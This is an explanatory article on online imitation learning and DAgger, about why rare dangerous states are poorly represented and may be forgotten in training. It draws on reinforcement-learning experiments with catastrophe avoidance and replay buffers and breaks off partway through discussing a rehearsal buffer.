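# Rare-state forgetting in online imitation learning, and resampling dangerous situations by uncertainty

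## What is online imitation learning, and which states are dangerous?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task by copying a person or program that can already do it. Engineers use it for tasks such as driving, flying or handling objects, where demonstrating the right behaviour is easier than writing it down as rules or as a score to maximise. In online imitation learning, the system also acts for itself during training, and an expert tells it what it should have done in the situations it got into.

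Suppose a car is learning to brake for pedestrians. Five times a second it receives a camera image, its speed and the distance to whatever is ahead. Together these make up the state, though strictly they are only an observation of it, a difference that matters little here. The policy is the function, usually a neural network, that turns the state into an action, in this case a pressure on the brake or the accelerator. The expert is the driving instructor whose actions the car should copy. The expert can also be a program. In *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) describes the expert as an oracle that one can ask for the right action in a given state without knowing how it finds the answer. The learner is the policy in training.

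A policy's state distribution is how often each kind of state occurs when the policy drives for many trips. An instructor who brakes early produces many states in which a pedestrian is 30 metres away and the car is already slowing, and almost none in which a pedestrian is 12 metres away and the car is at full speed. A policy that brakes late produces a different distribution on the same streets, because braking late changes everything the car's camera records for the next few seconds. This doesn't happen in ordinary supervised learning, where mislabelling one photograph doesn't change the next one.

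### Behaviour cloning and why it fails

The simplest way to imitate is behaviour cloning, which records the instructor's trips as pairs of state and action and trains a network to predict the action from the state. For a continuous action such as pedal pressure, training usually minimises the squared difference between the network's output and the instructor's action. For a choice among a few fixed actions, training raises the probability the network assigns to the instructor's choice. The instructor does not correct the car in states it reaches by its own driving.

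The weakness has been clear since the field's early days. Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* describes ALVINN, a small network that learned to steer a converted van in about five minutes by imitating a human driver. A good driver stays in the middle of the road, so the network never gets an example of steering back from the edge. Pomerleau also warned that a long straight stretch would make the network "forget" what it had learned about curves. To supply the missing recoveries, he used software to make fourteen sideways-shifted copies of each camera image and computed the steering that would bring the van back. He also kept a buffer of 200 road scenes to counter forgetting. Shifting works for lane position because the correct steering can be computed from geometry. It is harder to see an equivalent for a pedestrian half hidden behind a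 parked van.

In the braking example, the learner brakes a fraction of a second late. The pedestrian is now nearer, and the car faster, than in any trip the instructor recorded, so the network has to extrapolate and is more likely to be wrong again. A second mistake takes the car into a state even further from the recorded ones. The mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the policy reaches in use is called covariate shift, and the accumulation of mistakes it causes is called compounding error.

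*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) bounds how fast mistakes grow with the length of a trip. Let a trip consist of T decisions, and let ε be the share of decisions the learner gets wrong on states from the expert's trips. If mistakes had no effect on later states, the learner would make Tε mistakes per trip on average. For behaviour cloning, the general bound is T²ε. The learner stays on the expert's route until its first mistake, so the chance that it ever leaves the route is at most Tε. Once it has left, the training data don't determine what it does, and in the worst case it gets every remaining decision wrong, up to T of them. Multiplying the two gives T²ε, so doubling the length of the trip quadruples the bound, whereas linear growth would only double the number of mistakes. For example, twenty seconds of driving at five decisions a second gives T =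 100. If ε is one in a thousand, linear growth means 0.1 mistakes per trip, while the quadratic bound allows 10.

The effect appears in practice as well as in the worst case. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, trained a controller to steer in the racing game Super Tux Kart, on a floating track where the kart can fall off anywhere. Training on more laps of human driving did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were mostly alike and contained few examples of how to recover from the controller's mistakes. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, reports that the controller fell three to four times per lap even though it predicted the human's steering well. He rules out an inadequate model and overfitting, since a linear controller was adequate for the task and its error on held-out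 human data was close to its training error.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that cloning's error can also grow linearly rather than quadratically, if training uses the logarithmic loss (minus the logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the expert's action) and the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Under their assumptions, online correction cannot in general do better. One assumption is that some setting of the learner reproduces the expert exactly, which Bagnell had earlier called far too strict for most real problems. Foster and colleagues expect that the reported benefits of online methods are real and that current theory is too coarse to explain them.

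Errors can grow even faster when actions are continuous. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, constructed control problems in which the error of a smooth, deterministic learner grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though small disturbances in the system die out. Every method that learns from expert data alone has this problem, unless it produces a more complicated policy or the expert's trips cover a wide enough spread of states. In response to that result, *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) studies two remedies, committing to several actions at a time and adding exploration to the expert's demonstrations. Pedal pressure is continuous, so T² may underestimate the braking car's error.

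### DAgger, step by step

If the learner ends up in states for which it has no examples, the obvious fix is to collect examples there. Ross and Bagnell's first scheme did this with a separate policy for each time step, which is impractical for all but short drives. Ross and colleagues introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation), which needs only one policy, and most later work on online imitation learning builds on it.

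In the first round, the expert drives, and the recorded trips are used to train a first policy, as in behaviour cloning. From the second round on, the learner drives, either alone or sharing control with the expert. When they share control, the car executes the expert's action with probability β at each step and the learner's otherwise. β starts at 1 and then either falls gradually, for instance by half each round, or drops straight to zero. The argument for lowering it gradually is that early policies make mistakes that lead to states a better policy will never visit, and examples from those states are mostly wasted.

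The expert supplies the right action for every state the car passes through, no matter who is in control. This label goes into the dataset but does not control the car. So when the learner brakes late and the car arrives 14 metres from a pedestrian at full speed, that state enters the dataset with the label "brake hard". Training on all the old and new examples together produces the next policy.

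```
D ← empty dataset
learner[1] ← any policy
for i = 1 to N:
    drive several trips of T steps; at each step
        use the expert's action with probability β[i],
        otherwise the action of learner[i]
    for every state s visited:
        add (s, expert's action in s) to D
    learner[i+1] ← policy trained on all of D
return the learner that does best in validation
```

After 15 rounds of one lap each, DAgger produced a controller that never fell off the floating track. In theory, it also brings error growth back to linear, provided the expert can recover from the learner's mistakes.

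Ross and colleagues also tested DAgger on the platform game Super Mario Bros. The expert was a planning program that always jumped well ahead of an obstacle, so a cloned controller had no example of standing right up against one, and Mario often got stuck there. DAgger fixed this. But handing control to the learner at once gave slightly worse results than halving β each round (an average distance of 2,980 against 3,030, on stages about 4,200 long). Ross and colleagues suggest this is probably because Mario stood stuck in one place in the early rounds and filled the dataset with near-copies of the same state. The difference is small and might be noise, but the example illustrates how D fills with the states where the learner spends its time, whether or not they are useful.

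Bagnell says that aggregating the data keeps the learner from forgetting situations it learned earlier. Pomerleau's van shows why that matters. Old examples stay in the dataset D, but the algorithm doesn't fix what share of D they make up.

DAgger is still in use. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied it to language models that repair software, where the state is the whole history of the session and a larger model labels every turn. Their students, of 4 and 8 billion parameters, solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real software faults. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 points higher, respectively, than those of the best rival training method. In robotics the expert is often a person, and it is awkward for people to say what they would have done while somebody else was steering the machine. *Policy-Calibrated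 DAgger* (2026) credits recent progress to remote-control devices that follow the real robot and push back on the operator's hand, so that people can correct the robot close to the states it reaches. For driving, *RoG-DAgger* (2026) adds expert labels in states that an already trained policy reaches in the simulator CARLA, and reports the clearest gains in challenging states that were scarce in the original training data.

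### What makes a state dangerous

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018) defines danger states for reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards and has no expert to copy, but the definition also applies to imitation learning. A danger state is one from which the system could reach a catastrophe, such as a collision, in fewer than k steps, where k is a chosen number. Not every state is dangerous under this definition, because physical systems change gradually. A parked car, for example, will not be underwater a second later.

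Suppose the car travels at 10 metres per second, or 2 metres per decision, and needs 10 metres to stop. Let k be 10. A pedestrian standing in the road 50 metres ahead is 25 steps away, so the state is not dangerous. At 16 metres, the pedestrian is 8 steps away, so the state is dangerous. The car can delay braking for three decisions and still stop in time, but not for four. At 6 metres, the state also counts as dangerous under the definition, but no action can prevent the collision, and braking only makes it less severe.

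The 16-metre state matters most for imitation learning because the right and wrong actions there lead to different outcomes. Here, a dangerous state therefore means one from which a wrong action leads to serious failure within a few steps. When Lipton and colleagues set k too small, their system recognised danger only where catastrophe was already inevitable, and the warning did not seem to help. On a real street, it is hard to tell whether failure can still be avoided. *RoG-DAgger* estimates this by projecting the surrounding traffic forward on the assumption that nobody reacts, and the estimate can fail when another road user changes their mind.

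A yes-or-no boundary at k steps is crude. *Accurately Predicting Probabilities of Safety-Critical Rare Events for Intelligent Systems* (Bai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) uses a graded measure called criticality, which is the probability that a safety-critical event follows within a given time from the current state. Unlike a count of steps, criticality distinguishes a pedestrian walking towards the kerb from one standing at a bus stop. It is hard to estimate, though, because the probability is very small and there are very few events to estimate it from.

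Lipton and colleagues' definition also requires that a system acting optimally rarely enters danger states. They include this condition because their method penalises the system for approaching danger, which does little harm to performance only if good behaviour seldom leads there. The condition is unhelpful for the present question because it combines danger with rarity, and a state can have one without the other.

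A measure of how little data the learner has had, such as epistemic uncertainty, would tend to flag rare states, even harmless ones, and miss dangerous states that are common. For example, a hot-air balloon over an empty country road may appear in one in a million images, so the measure would tend to flag it, although a slightly odd pedal pressure there would harm nobody. On a busy shopping street, people walk a metre or two from the car and one sharp turn of the wheel would hit someone within a second, so almost every state is dangerous. The measure would tend to miss these states because any dataset of city driving contains thousands of examples of them.

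The hard cases are both rare and dangerous, such as a child running out from between parked cars. *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (2022) calls the rarity of safety-critical events, in an environment with so many variables, the root cause of the safety problem in self-driving. In DAgger, these events become even rarer as the learner improves. Corrections come only from states that the car visits during training. A learner that brakes well seldom gets close to a pedestrian at speed, so it collects few corrections in the states where a mistake would do the most harm.

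## Why does DAgger collect so few dangerous states?

A learner can end up with few usable examples of danger for several reasons. The car may never get into a dangerous situation during training, or the dangerous situations it does get into may become a tiny part of a growing dataset. The training setup may delete the examples, or later training may undo what the network learned from them. The expert may also take control before a situation turns dangerous. Any of these problems can produce a car that brakes badly when a child runs into the road, but they need different remedies. A bigger data store, for example, helps only if the setup was deleting examples.

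### Danger that never occurs in training

A situation that comes up once in a million decisions has about a 90% chance of being absent from 100,000 recorded states, which would leave the expert no example of it to label.

The shortage of dangerous states partly corrects itself during training when the learner's own driving causes the danger. If the learner starts braking too late again, the next round contains more near misses, and the expert labels them. The shortage corrects itself much less when the danger is a child running out from between parked cars. The car's driving has little influence on how often children run out, so a learner that has forgotten the right reaction gets few extra labeled examples of it.

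Plain DAgger does at least let dangerous situations develop. *DropoutDAgger* (2017) points out that DAgger's rule for choosing whether the expert or the learner acts ignores how unsafe the learner's action is.

### Dilution

*DADAgger* (2023) criticises DAgger for querying the expert on every observation, regardless of which labels are most useful for training. Twenty seconds at a red light produce 100 labelled states, nearly all alike, while a near miss may produce five. DAgger never deletes data, so the number of dangerous examples never falls, but their share of the dataset shrinks whenever the new data contain a smaller proportion of them than the old.

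The share of dangerous states matters because training minimises the average error over the dataset, so states that make up 0.4% of the data get 0.4% of the weight. If the engineer fixes the number of updates, training also uses each dangerous example less often as the dataset grows. This doesn't happen if the engineer fixes the number of passes over the whole dataset instead. With ten passes, for example, training uses every example ten times, however large the dataset gets.

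### Lost data and lost skill

DAgger keeps all its data, but many related methods don't. SEARN, an older method, trains each round's policy only on that round's data, according to *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018). *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018) contrasts DAgger with most reinforcement learning methods, which fit only fresh data. A fixed-size replay buffer falls in between. Once it is full, each new example typically replaces the oldest one, and the oldest examples come from the worst-driving policies, which had the most near misses.

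In their Mario experiments, Ross and colleagues ran SEARN with different values of α, which controls how much of the old policy survives each round. At α = 1 the new policy replaces the old one completely, and the results were unstable. The same setting did about as well as DAgger in a handwriting task, which Ross and colleagues attributed to the policy affecting only a small part of the input, the previously predicted letter. Forgetting could explain the instability in Mario, but replacing the whole policy also abruptly changes which states the game reaches, and nobody checked whether Mario failed at obstacles he had earlier mastered.

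A policy can lose a skill even if every training example is still on disk. A network uses the same weights for all situations, so an update that improves steering on an open road also slightly changes the pedal pressure for a pedestrian 12 metres away, an effect called interference. Training regularly on pedestrian examples corrects this, but they may come up too rarely if each round continues from the previous network and trains mostly on new data. Measurements are needed to show how much skill trained policies actually lose this way.

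### An expert who takes over early

*Policy-Calibrated DAgger* describes HG-DAgger, a variant in which a human takes control whenever the system enters an unsafe state and hands it back once the system is safe. In SafeDAgger, the expert also takes over in unsafe situations, and only the states in which it intervened go into the dataset. According to *Safe Learning of Locomotion Skills from MPC* (2024), this design prevents catastrophic failures during training and avoids filling the dataset with repetitive data.

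That second benefit works against dilution, and the share of states near the edge of danger may well be higher than in plain DAgger. But the dataset lacks the later part of the dangerous situation. The car from before needs 10 metres to stop. If the expert always takes over when the pedestrian is 20 metres away, the dataset will contain pedestrians at 16 and 14 metres with the car already slowing, but never one at 12 metres with the car at full speed, where braking would still work. Once the expert is no longer in the car, a learner that brakes late will reach that state without ever having had a label for it. How much is missing depends on the gating rule, which decides when the expert takes over.

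Plain DAgger has a mild version of this problem in its early rounds, while β is above zero. When β is one half, the learner makes three decisions in a row only one time in eight, so it rarely delays braking for long.

Suppose the dataset keeps everything and the expert's label for each state never changes. No data can be lost, but situations that never arose are still missing and dilution continues. If the setup allows early takeover, it still prevents dangerous states from being recorded. The policy can lose skill only through the training procedure. Training a fresh network on the whole dataset each round prevents damage from the order in which the data arrived, though a small network may still lack the capacity to fit rare states as well as common ones. A change in the correct answer can't explain poor behaviour in a dangerous state either, because the old label is still right.

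### A worked example

Suppose DAgger runs for ten rounds, starting with the first in which the learner drives, and each round adds 10,000 states. In round one, 2% of the new states are dangerous, and to keep the arithmetic easy, we assume this share halves every round. The table compares a learner that keeps all its data with one that keeps only data from the last three rounds.

| Round | New dangerous states | Dangerous share, all data kept | Dangerous share, last three rounds kept |
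|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 50 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 12.5 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 7 | 3.1 | 0.6% | 0.07% |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.4% | 0.009% |

If all data is kept, the final dataset of 100,000 states contains about 400 dangerous ones. Networks usually train on small random batches, and a batch of 64 contains 0.26 dangerous states on average. Because of this dilution, about 77% of batches contain no dangerous states, but the network still gets a dangerous example roughly every fourth batch.

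Keeping only the last three rounds leaves about 2.7 dangerous states among the 30,000, so one appears about every 170 batches. The car drove the same trips and the expert gave the same labels in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from deleting the earlier rounds.

Even the 400 examples may be less useful than they seem, because three-quarters come from the first two rounds, when the learner drove worst. The figures for the three-round window may be too pessimistic, because a learner that forgot how to brake would soon have more near misses, which would raise the share of dangerous states again. For danger that the car causes itself, the learner's skill might rise and fall rather than steadily decline.

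### What DAgger's guarantee covers

DAgger comes with a mathematical guarantee, so it is natural to ask whether it rules out bad behaviour in rare dangerous states. Ross and colleagues proved that, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies DAgger has produced satisfies

```
J(π̂) ≤ J(π*) + u · T · ε_N + O(1)
```

The symbols mean the following:

- J(π) is the expected total cost of a trip driven by policy π, where each step costs between 0 and 1.
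- π̂ is the policy from DAgger's sequence that does best on the states it visits itself, and π* is the expert.
- T is the number of decisions in a trip.
- N is the number of rounds, and ε_N is the average error of the best single policy the learner could have chosen, judged with hindsight on the states visited in all N rounds. Each state counts as often as the car visited it.
- u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost of the rest of the trip, if the expert takes over straight afterwards.
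- O(1) is a remainder that does not grow with T.

The proof assumes that the training error is strongly convex (roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point) and that each round contains unlimited trips. Under these assumptions, the number of rounds N must grow roughly in proportion to u·T. With a fixed number of trips per round, the proven guarantee needs on the order of u²T² rounds, though the DAgger paper suggests that a finer analysis could lower this. The paper's experiments used 20 rounds. The guarantee holds for a policy picked at random from the sequence, but not necessarily for the last one.

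The bound accounts for danger only through u, the largest possible extra cost of one action by the learner. The proof considers trips in which the learner drives the first part and the expert drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later adds the extra cost of one action by the learner. Summing these costs over all steps gives the exact difference between the learner's cost and the expert's. To get the bound, Ross and colleagues then replace each cost with u times the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's, so a late brake on an empty road counts the same as a missed brake in front of a child.

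If the expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is a small constant, which gives the linear growth mentioned earlier. If a single mistake can ruin the whole trip, u can be as large as T, and the bound becomes quadratic and no better than the one for behaviour cloning, as Foster and colleagues also point out. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* (2024) proves that even in this case, a DAgger variant in which the expert labels whole trips needs no more data than cloning, but that is not a reason to prefer the variant.

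In the braking example, one missed decision makes almost no difference when the pedestrian is 16 metres away, but makes a collision certain at 10 metres. So u depends on a state that the car may reach once in thousands of trips.

Suppose that 0.1% of the states a learner visits are dangerous, and that it takes the wrong action in half of them but is perfect everywhere else. It agrees with the expert 99.95% of the time, but an episode of 1,000 steps contains one dangerous state on average, and therefore 0.5 wrong actions. These errors may be clustered. If each dangerous encounter lasts ten steps, only one episode in ten contains an encounter, with about five errors in it, which is still alarming for a car.

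A second learner could make the same number of mistakes, but all in harmless states and none in dangerous ones. Its average error would also be 0.05%. If a crash makes every later step cost 1, u can be close to 1,000. With ε_N = 0.05%, the bound then gives an extra cost of up to 500 out of a maximum of 1,000 for either learner, which is correct for both but doesn't distinguish between them.

Choosing the final policy by its average validation error has the same weakness. Among 10,000 validation states, only about ten would be dangerous. A policy that stopped making mistakes in those ten would make five fewer errors. One that reduced its error rate on all other states from 1% to 0.9% would make about ten fewer, so it would be chosen instead.

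### Is it wrong to weight states by how often they occur?

If the aim is to keep the average cost low, however, a state should count in proportion to how often the learner visits it, as it does in the exact sum in the proof. Devoting much of a small network to a situation that arises once in a billion decisions may cause more crashes elsewhere than it prevents. If the network is large enough and the data plentiful enough to get every state right, the weights hardly matter, because doing well in one state doesn't require doing worse in another.

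I think this reply is correct but incomplete, because the sum multiplies the visits to a state by the cost of the mistakes made there, and a plain label contains no information about cost. In the framework of *On Efficient Online Imitation Learning via Classification* (Li and Zhang, 2022), a plain label amounts to assigning the worst-case cost to every wrong action. Alternatively, the expert can estimate how much each possible action would add to the cost of the trip. Staying off the brake at 10 metres would then be assigned the cost of a collision, and braking slightly late at 50 metres a cost near zero. One way to get such estimates is to try an action and let the expert finish the trip, which is fine in a simulator but unacceptable with a real pedestrian.

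When a network has limited capacity, it matters more that some errors are more harmful than others. Suppose a small network can learn to handle either the 400 dangerous states in the worked example or 1,000 states in which the car should steer a little further from a row of bollards, but not both. Minimising the average error favours the states near the bollards because there are more of them.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes how a driving policy that receives its own previous action as an input can learn to repeat that action, because drivers who are braking usually keep braking. Repeating the previous action matches the expert almost all the time, but it fails when the action has to change, such as when the driver first brakes for a pedestrian. Spencer and colleagues say that the learner's error then "concentrates unevenly". They attribute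 the problem to limited data, or to a learner that cannot represent the expert, rather than to confusion about cause and effect.

The reply also holds only if conditions after training match those during training, because the guarantee covers only the environment where the learner collected its data. If the car with the 0.05% error is moved to a district where dangerous states are ten times as common, and it still gets half of them wrong, it makes five such errors per episode instead of 0.5, although the policy hasn't changed.

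### When no available policy can match the expert

A learner's policy class is the set of policies it could end up with. For a neural network, these are all the policies one can get by changing its weights. The expert's policy is often not in this set, which theorists call misspecification. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of human drivers who recognise hand gestures at junctions when the car cannot. ε_N may then stay above zero however long training continues, so it matters which mistakes the learner makes.

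DAgger-style training can choose the wrong ones. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a skier. The expert takes a fast route down at no cost. The learner has only two policies to choose from:

- The first takes an easy route, which costs 1 in total.
- The second starts down the fast route like the expert, then can't keep up and pays 1 at every later step. On a run of 1,000 steps, that comes to 999.

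At the top, the fast-route policy agrees with the expert, while the easy-route policy disagrees. Further down the fast route, both policies would take the same wrong action, so their errors there are equal. The fast-route policy therefore always has the smaller imitation error, even though it is disastrous. DAgger's guarantee relies on average error approaching that of the best policy in hindsight, and any method with this property will end up choosing the fast-route policy almost every time.

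Li and Zhang also prove that penalizing each action by its true extra cost doesn't help here. This cost is calculated as if the expert takes over after the action, so starting down the fast route adds no cost if the expert can ski it. With cost-weighted labels, a car can therefore learn that a missed brake is serious, but it can't learn to avoid situations that only the expert could handle.

In their earlier paper, Li and Zhang also construct problems in which any learner that picks one policy from its class each round stays worse than the best policy in hindsight by a fixed margin, however many rounds it gets. Each policy looks bad on the states it visits itself. This doesn't contradict Ross and colleagues, because their proof assumes a strongly convex error and a count of wrong actions isn't convex. Picking a policy at random at every step, instead of once per trip, avoids the problem.

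Whether the learner needs new labels depends partly on which states the expert visits. If the learner reaches states that the expert never visits, Spencer and colleagues argue, it has to ask the expert for labels. Suppose instead that the expert visits all of them at least occasionally, and let C be the largest factor by which the learner visits any state more often than the expert does. Then cloning's extra cost is at most T·C·u·ε, where ε is the error on the expert's states. With a simulator to measure which states the learner visits, one can correct for the mismatch using only the old demonstrations, and under further assumptions the bound no longer depends on C. For rare dangers C can be large. If driving at full speed with a pedestrian 12 metres ahead makes up one in 100,000 of the expert's states and one in 1,000 of the learner's, C is at least 100.

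*Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) examines how far better algorithms could help. It proves that methods which add up a separate error for each step can do worse than the best policy in the class by a factor proportional to the length of the trip, even with unlimited data. This result covers some online methods, including Ross and Bagnell's early scheme with a separate policy for each time step. The proof uses an example in which the best policy is extremely close to the expert, so it is little guide to the size of the effect in practice. Another way of fitting the policy avoids the growth in principle but is impractical to compute. For one simple family of models, the paper shows under a standard cryptographic assumption that no efficient algorithm can remove this growth.

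Espinosa-Dice and colleagues argue that a learner that can't avoid all mistakes needs to act in the environment to find out which ones are serious. They also cite a proof that no method can do this efficiently in every case, because the number of queries to the expert or to a simulator can grow with the number of policies in the class, even if the expert reports the exact long-term value of an action instead of a label. Their method, which needs extra assumptions, has the learner practise from states that good policies within its abilities would reach, as well as from the expert's states. A car that can't read hand gestures would practise approaching the junction slowly, as a driver who couldn't read them would.

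Sometimes a learner gets the right examples and still can't use them. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) tested a DAgger-like loop on language models that write programs to simulate an environment. The loop supplied examples that distinguished a rarely applied rule of the environment from the alternatives, but the models still failed to work out the rule.

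## Do trained policies forget rare dangers?

The most direct evidence that policies forget rare dangers comes from reinforcement learning, where agents that had learned to avoid a catastrophe started causing it again. The experiments in imitation learning show that policies lose ordinary skills when engineers throw away old data, which is a related but different problem.

### Agents that return to the cliff

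In experiments first released in 2016 and revised in 2018, Lipton and colleagues trained deep Q-networks, which estimate how much reward will follow from each possible action. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate.

The first task, Adventure Seeker, is a toy problem built to provoke forgetting. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right, at a position between 0 and 1. Each move shifts the player left or right by 0.01, plus random noise of about the same size. The reward at each step equals the position, so standing higher earns more. The episode ends if the player falls off either end of the hill. A good policy only needs to move right when the player is below some threshold position and left when the player is above it. The network quickly learned to avoid falling, but with further training it started moving right everywhere, and the player fell off again.

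The second task, Cart-Pole, is a standard test in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The episode ends if the pole falls or the cart runs off the screen. A perfect policy never fails, but the network's failure rate leveled off above zero.

Lipton and colleagues attribute both results to the agent's success. Once it avoids the edge, its new data contain almost no falls. The replay buffer deletes or dilutes the old ones, leaving little to stop the estimates near the edge from drifting. This explanation combines lost data, dilution and interference, which the experiments don't separate. The task also makes relapse easy, because the reward keeps rising up to the edge.

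Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a second network that predicts the probability of a catastrophe within the next k steps. After each catastrophe, the last k states go into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. The fear model always trains on half danger and half safe states, however rare catastrophes have become. Its prediction F then lowers the value that the main network learns for an action leading to state s′:

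```
target = reward + max Q(s′, a) − λ · F(s′)
```

Here the maximum is over the next actions a, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. With k = 5 and λ = 40, all the fearful agents in Adventure Seeker stopped falling within 14 runs. Cart-Pole needed k = 20 because five steps' warning came too late. Results on Atari games were less consistent. In Seaquest, the fearful agent scored higher than the ordinary one but lost lives about as often.

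A negative result in the same paper matters more for anyone planning to resample dangerous states. Lipton and colleagues also tried sampling catastrophic states more often when updating the ordinary network, but it did no better than without the extra sampling. They report no figures for this comparison. They conclude that the agent seems to need the notion of a danger zone around the catastrophe.

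One likely reason for the failure is specific to Q-learning. The fall only gives the network the value of the final step, but the mistake may have happened several steps earlier. The value of that earlier action depends on the network's own estimates for the states in between, which may be wrong. In imitation learning, a dangerous state is stored with the expert's action for that state, so training on it again teaches the right action directly. The failed remedy therefore suggests that the choice of states to repeat matters, but it is only weak evidence against repeating states at all. *Replay in Deep Learning* (2021), a review, describes a similar result, in which selecting experiences by the size of the prediction error or the reward did little to prevent forgetting, while selecting them to cover the state space worked about as well as an unlimited buffer.

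### Switching off learning

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) came closer to isolating the cause in *Trial without Error*. They counted it as a catastrophe when the agent's paddle in the video game Pong went close to the bottom of the screen. Nothing in the ordinary game discourages this, so the agent had to learn to avoid it from penalties alone.

For about four hours, a person watched the agent play Pong at reduced speed, replaced each catastrophic action with a safe one and gave the agent a penalty. A classifier trained on the person's decisions then took over and blocked every later attempt. The blocked attempts show what the agent would have done unsupervised. After mastering the game, the agent still tried a catastrophic action about once in a hundred episodes.

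One obvious explanation is that the agent picked its actions at random, according to the probabilities its network assigned, so even a sound policy would occasionally choose a bad one. Another is that further training kept damaging the policy. Saunders and colleagues tested the first by making the agent always take its most probable action, and the second by setting the learning rate, which controls the size of each update, to zero. The table gives attempted catastrophes per episode.

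| How the agent chose its action | Still learning | Learning rate zero |
|---|---|---|
| At random, by the network's probabilities | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always the most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

The attempts became more frequent when the agent always took the most probable action instead of choosing randomly, so random choice was not the whole explanation. The network sometimes rated the catastrophic action as the best one. Stopping the updates cut the attempts by three-quarters when the agent chose randomly, and to zero when it always took the most probable action. While updates continued, the probability of a catastrophic action moved between one in a billion and 0.3, long after the agent had mastered the game.

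This agent had no replay buffer. It updated its network every 20 steps on its most recent experience, so an old penalty could affect its behaviour only through the weights. Dilution of a stored dataset therefore can't explain the result. The remaining explanations are discarded data and interference between updates.

The test shows that continued updating causes the lapses. It doesn't quite show that a lack of dangerous examples in the updates is the reason, since noisy updates might make any policy fluctuate. Mixing stored examples of catastrophes back into training would have helped settle this.

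Saunders and colleagues also measured how quickly dangerous examples became rarer. Early in training, one observation in 166 was a catastrophe, but after about 200,000 frames the rate was roughly one in 100,000. The person had needed 120 examples of catastrophes to train the classifier. At 0.8 seconds per observation, collecting that many would take about four hours at the early rate and 110 days at the later one.

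A late rise in catastrophes can also have causes other than forgetting. In another game, Road Runner, an early version of the classifier worked well for 16 million frames, and then deaths rose almost to the level of an unsupervised agent. The agent had found a corner at the top of the screen where the classifier failed to recognise the danger. Nobody had changed the classifier in the meantime, so the failure came from a gap in its training data rather than from forgetting.

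### How much old data an agent needs

If discarded data causes forgetting, a larger buffer should help, and in several experiments it did. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Complex Synapses* (2018) found that Cart-Pole agents with too small a buffer never became stable. Having the agents continue to take some random actions, which should keep bad states in the data, didn't produce good, stable performance either. In *Boosting Soft Actor-Critic* (2019), simulated walking robots with a buffer of 100,000 steps learned fastest at first, then levelled off while those with larger buffers overtook them. The paper suggests that the small-buffer robots forgot how to act in states that had left the buffer, but doesn't test them in those states.

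*Event Tables for Efficient Experience Replay* (2022) comes closer to such a test. In training, its agent always started an obstacle course from the same corner and soon learned a path that avoided the spikes. The experimenters then tested it from a slightly different square, close to where the spikes were a danger. An agent that stored its encounters with spikes separately did better there than one with an ordinary buffer. The paper's explanation is that an ordinary buffer fills up with experience of the safe path, while the separate store keeps the spike encounters however well the agent performs.

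*Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay* (2020) varied the size of the replay buffer separately from the age of the policies that had filled it. On most Atari games, agents did better when their data came from more recent policies, but games with sparse rewards were the exception. According to the paper, a better agent spends more time in the high-scoring parts of a game, so recent data teach it more about those parts. Average scores could hide rare-state forgetting, because an agent can gain more from practising common situations than it loses in rare ones.

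### What changes when an expert supplies the labels

A Q-network partly computes its own training targets. If its estimates for one state drift, the targets for neighbouring states drift too, and training can spread the error. DAgger, the method of Ross and colleagues, doesn't have this problem because it stores each state with the expert's action. A state labelled "brake hard" at 12 metres keeps that label in every later round. There is also no reward for moving towards the edge. These differences remove two likely causes of the relapses in Adventure Seeker.

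Interference and dilution remain problems, as does data loss if storage is limited. *Following High-level Navigation Instructions on a Simulated Quadcopter with Imitation Learning* (2018) uses a DAgger variant with such a limit. Each round, it discards a fixed number of flights, adds the same number of new ones and makes one training pass over the updated set. This keeps memory use fixed but loses DAgger's guarantees. The paper says the stored flights stabilize training much as a replay buffer does in Q-learning, so old data seem to matter even when the labels never change.

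Full DAgger can also get worse with more rounds. In one city-driving experiment, its success fell from 46 to 36 of 100 episodes, but an overall score doesn't show which states caused the drop. A direct test would measure the learner's error on a fixed, held-out set of dangerous states after every round. Comparing a learner that trains on its newest data with one retrained from scratch on everything would then show whether the learner had lost a skill or never learned it.

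### Training a driver on new data only

Kamrani, Elers and colleagues came close to that comparison in *MARIODAGGER*, but they measured how far a car could follow a road, not how it handled rare dangers. A network used camera images to steer a simulated car moving at a constant 20 kilometres per hour. It first trained on 901 examples of a person driving around one track. Each later round added between 418 and 491 examples, mostly from places where the car had failed and the person had corrected it.

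Storing and retraining on everything takes memory and time, so Kamrani and colleagues tried two ways of preserving old skills while discarding most of the old data. The first is a rehearsal buffer, a small random sample of past examples added to the new data in each round. They filled it by reservoir sampling. Once the buffer holds k examples, the nth example to arrive enters with probability k/n and replaces a randomly chosen one, so every example seen so far is equally likely to be in the buffer. Their buffer held only 23 examples, about 5% of a round's data.

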